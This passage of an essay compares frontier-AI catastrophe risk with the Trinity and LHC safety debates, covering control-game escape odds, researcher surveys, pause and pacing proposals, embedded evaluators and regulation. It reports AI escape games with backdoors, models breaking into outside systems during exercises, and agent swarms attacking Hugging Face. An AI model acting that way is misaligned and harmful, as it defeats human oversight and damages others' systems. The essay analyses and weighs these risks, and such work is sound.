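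The 90% is not a risk bound either, because the assumptions don't all exaggerate the danger. Instructing every Houdini to misbehave does, but the backdoors were often obvious to people, which makes the Guard's job too easy. The success rates also depend on the chosen gap of 400 points, and they fall as it widens. A risk estimate would require knowing how likely a real system is to attempt an escape, what other safeguards it would face, and how closely a real escape resembles the game. Wargames relies on invented stories rather than anything like a measured cross section, and its narrator put the same fictional scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, into 12% of them as someone for the AI to manipulate. Debate's better figure is not very reassuring, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

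Tegmark may sincerely believe the 90% figure, but the published calculation doesn't establish it. Even the number that inspired the name "Compton constant" has changed in retelling. Pearl Buck reported Arthur Compton's limit as three in a million, but the paper gives it as three in 100,000 and the newspaper as one in three million.

The paper's other proposal is more useful. If companies hand control to a stronger system at regular intervals $\tau$, and each handover has a probability $p$ of permanent failure, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

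$$t_{1/2} = \tau\,\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

If there is one handover a year and each carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the cumulative risk reaches 50% after about 69 years. With a 10% risk each time, it reaches 50% in less than seven years. Someone who would accept a 1% risk once might reasonably refuse to take it every year.

### What researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers give much lower probabilities than Tegmark's, though still enormous by the standards of the collider debate. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had run a tournament in which specialists and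 experienced forecasters tried to persuade one another. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%, a gap that months of argument had barely narrowed.

Both surveys are old for this field, and respondents have seen a lot of new evidence since. The answers were also inconsistent. In Grace's survey, the median estimate was 5% for AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment, but a different group gave a median of 10% for the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. People who had worked out a probability would not make that mistake as a group, so these numbers are better read as a record of how worried researchers are.

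Prominent individuals disagree even more. Engels and colleagues list Geoffrey Hinton among those who think loss of control is the default outcome, cite an estimate of 10 to 20% by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and report that Yann LeCun considers the probability negligible. Particle physicists had no comparable disagreement about the LHC, and would have considered even a one in 50 million chance of catastrophe high.

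Physicists disagree about whether the vacuum can decay, but they could still agree that colliders were safe, because the cosmic-ray argument works whichever of them is right. AI researchers disagree just as widely and have no such argument, so each person's estimate of the risk depends on their own view of how minds, training and institutions work.

Particle physicists had strong reasons to keep any doubts to themselves. In AI, by contrast, insiders warn of disaster while raising money. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list every conceivable risk in a prospectus to avoid lawsuits, and some critics dismiss such warnings as hype. The warnings are therefore weak evidence of how large the danger is, but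 they do show that the AI industry, unlike CERN, is not uniformly reassuring about the risks.

### Prohibition until there is a consensus on safety

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. An interview in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives the reasoning: people keep tigers in cages because people are smarter, and Alan Turing expected in 1951 that machines smarter than people would end up in charge. The interview also argues that most people want AI tools they can control.

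Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the case more starkly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, writing that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They argue that training rewards a system's behaviour without determining its goals, and that a superintelligence with almost any goal of its own would have a use for the resources people need. They also think humanity would get only one attempt, since nobody would be left to learn from a failure.

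In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He writes that slowing to 50 isn't enough: "You need to stop the car!" He thinks a company should stop even if its rivals don't.

Amodei has given the most developed reply. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build the technology first and because people would lose great benefits. He also believes that safe AI is possible. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have been wasted because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology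 by experimenting on bacteria, and wrote that today's models are far more informative. This is a good argument against a pause in 2023, but it weakens the case against pausing now, since researchers could use the time to study current models.

The argument about rivals is harder to answer. A company that stops alone gains the world little time and gives up its influence over those that continue. But its rivals may depend partly on its progress. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out that Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms. An American slowdown would therefore slow China too, though nobody has shown by how much.

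*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. Lifland would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

### Reducing the risk in stages

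The leading AI companies already work in stages, at least on paper. Their safety frameworks set thresholds of dangerous ability, such as OpenAI's "High" level for biology, and list the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. Amodei's general justification is that risks can never be zero, but with the right choices "we can make them very small". He rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

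The danger from an AI system depends on how its developers train, test and guard it, whereas the danger in the physics cases depended on laws of nature that nobody could change. The Compton constant for AI therefore varies with what developers do. A company could only calculate it for a particular plan, and would have to include the chance that people fail to follow the plan. The public is also exposed to the risk from every other company's plan. "All it takes is the defection of one company", Amodei writes in a passage that Stanton (2026) quotes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

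Amodei's November proposals for legislation would require companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block training or release. Companies would also have to admit outside evaluators. A much stronger model could not help develop its successors for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days, and the law would moderate the pace of the whole industry. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and has postponed training its next model from November to January.

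Lifland used a forecasting model to estimate how much time these measures would buy.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are medians from very wide ranges, and they assume that a company applies the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland expects the postponed training run to delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the wait. Häggström's cruder arithmetic also suggests a short delay. If six more generations of models lead to the point of no return, six waits of 14 days add up to less than three months.

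Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Neither has derived his estimate from a theory of how to make AI safe, because there isn't one. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts that careful work by competent people will be enough, without arguing for it.

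"Very small" is also vague. If losing control of advanced AI would kill everyone, even a one-in-a-million chance of it means about 8,000 expected deaths by Adrian Kent's method, far more than Kent thought people would accept for a collider. A 10% risk would have to fall 100,000-fold to reach one in a million.

Westover (2026) criticises a popular version of the staged approach in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. In this version, a company must halt if auditors find its safety case unconvincing. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to make judgements without a principled basis, under heavy pressure to let the company continue, and would end up approving dangerous models. He also warns against planning to stop only at the last moment, since stopping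 may take longer than expected.

Rainer Plaga wanted CERN to work in stages too. Working in stages makes sense when danger grows gradually and early failures are survivable. The AI incidents of 2026 have been survivable so far, but surviving one stage doesn't show that the next will be survivable. Amodei called for a slowdown partly because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

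Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop development if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for everyone to stop until scientists agree that it can. While the evidence remains unclear, Amodei's rule allows development to continue and the Statement's rule forbids it, so much of the dispute is about who bears the burden of proof.

### The view that AI is another false alarm

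LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, is the best-known defender of the view that the danger is imaginary. In 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He also wrote that before worrying about controlling superhuman AI, researchers needed some hint of how to design "a system smarter than a house cat". He argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make AI reliable gradually, as they did with jet aircraft.

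His remark about cats was an argument about timing, and it is weaker now than when he made it. The point about domination is better, because it undermines the comparison with tigers. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't assume that AI will seek power for its own sake. In 2026, models broke into outside systems while just trying to complete the exercises they had been given. Engineers made aircraft safe by investigating crashes, each of which killed at most a few hundred people. AI developers can learn in the same way only if the early accidents are small.

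The false alarms that bombs would ignite the atmosphere and that colliders would destroy the Earth, considered only as a track record, are very weak evidence against an AI catastrophe. If a fraction $q$ of such alarms were genuine, the chance that $n$ of them would all prove false is $(1-q)^n$. Two false alarms exclude, with 95% confidence, only values of $q$ above 78%. A hundred would lower that limit to 3%, which would still be worryingly high. The record could also only ever contain false alarms, because nobody would survive to count a true one.

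Physicists had arguments about nitrogen, cosmic rays and white dwarfs for dismissing the earlier fears, which didn't fade just because time passed. The history does give LeCun some support on a narrower point, that a vivid description of a disaster and a frightened public are poor evidence that the disaster can happen.

### Whether this would be an indefinite halt

If Westover is right, requiring a demonstration like the physicists' would, for now, mean a halt with no known end. The halt could end if researchers found a suitable theory. But a strict numerical limit such as Kent's $10^{-15}$ a year could well make it permanent, because a technology with no natural counterpart may never have evidence that strong.

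The Statement on Superintelligence sets a lower bar. It asks for a broad consensus, which particle physicists reached about the LHC without agreeing on any figure for the risk. It also covers only superintelligence, so companies could keep using and studying weaker systems. But it is hard to say where superintelligence begins, because nobody can reliably predict which abilities a larger model will have.

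Some people fear that a pause would never end. In a forum post, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on a momentum of investment that would be hard to restart, and that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Leicht's (2026) concern in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* is that it would be a blunder to halt and then resume in a worse position. He prefers adjusting the speed of development to how well institutions are coping.

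Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, finds the fear of a permanent halt to AI development almost incomprehensible. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) compares it to a person on fire refusing to be put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if the technology is so valuable, people won't forget about it.

Particle physics offers some evidence both for and against the view that a halt to AI development would become permanent. After Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, physicists remained interested in high energies, and the LHC found the Higgs particle in 2012. But more than 30 years after the cancellation, nobody has built a collider that reaches the 40 TeV planned for that machine. AI has far more commercial value than a collider, which makes a permanent halt less likely and a temporary one harder to enforce.

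A simple calculation shows how much waiting would have to achieve. Suppose a year's delay costs $d$ lives that AI would have saved, and a catastrophe would kill all $N$ people alive. Counting only those deaths, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than

$$\Delta p = \frac{d}{N}.$$

About 60 million people die each year. If AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay has to lower the risk by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. If AI would have prevented one death in ten, 0.07 points is enough. The required reduction would be smaller if we counted future generations and larger if we counted lost prosperity. Someone who accepts the 5% median from Grace's survey should therefore favour a year's delay if it would remove at least a seventh of the risk, while someone who thinks, like LeCun, that the risk is negligible should oppose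 any delay.

The disagreement about what researchers could do with the time therefore matters a great deal. A delay that they waste, or that only lets a less careful rival catch up, leads to deaths without bringing any benefit.

### Waiting, rivals and who bears the risk

The pressures on the people deciding were different in each case.

| | Trinity, 1945 | LHC, 2008 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
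| Cost of waiting | possibly a longer war | later discoveries | later cures and economic gains |
| Rivals | Germany, until it surrendered in May | none with a comparable machine | several American companies, and China |
| Who shared the risk | everyone, without being told | everyone, after a public debate | everyone, during a public debate |

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. Germany surrendered before the Trinity test, but the work continued, with Japan as the remaining enemy. A race can keep a project going even after the original rival is gone, which is a reason for caution when AI companies cite competition with China to justify their speed.

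CERN had little reason to rush the start of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). When a magnet connection failed in September 2008, the LHC stood idle for more than a year, and the world lost very little. CERN could just as well have delayed the start by a year to give outside specialists time to examine the safety review.

Delaying AI could do much more harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But the companies also stand to make a great deal of money. According to Basu, Anthropic's prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The political scientist David Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's concern has not been enough to make him delay Anthropic's sale of shares. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would delay its own sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", while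 it reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors.

Eric Johnson's objection that CERN's physicists had a stake in the answer applies more strongly to AI executives, who have far more to gain. They would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, but they might still accept more risk than the public would.

### Who reviews frontier models now

In the United States, companies decide for themselves whether to train and release a frontier model. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's order, which had placed requirements on AI developers. On 2 June 2026 he signed a new order that provides for voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land. Senator Mark Warner welcomed it but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026).

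After the summer's incidents, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks both, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves.

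Outside evaluators have also begun working inside the companies. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them roughly the same access as employees. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece 2026) quotes a post in which Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had this access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four groups publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

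Embedded evaluators have some advantages over CERN's reviewers. They don't work for the company, they can examine how it trains models as well as the finished product, and several organisations can check one another. But CERN's reviewers reported to a Council of governments that could have refused to let the collider start, and METR has no comparable body to report to. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up.

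Amodei's proposed law would provide some of that force by letting the government block a model. Lifland supports this power but expects contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment isn't good enough to avoid them. A regulator would have the same difficulty as the auditors Westover describes, but wouldn't have a company's financial interest in the answer.

Amodei would also leave states free to go further in most areas and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. That is firmer than a draft Anthropic bill leaked in October, which would have overridden a good deal of state law, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it can do little about extinction, which would leave nobody to sue. Richard Posner valued that loss at $600 trillion, 300 times the value of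 a $2 trillion company.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI legislation a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto. Without a law, a company can release a model even after an evaluator publishes the conclusion that it is too dangerous.
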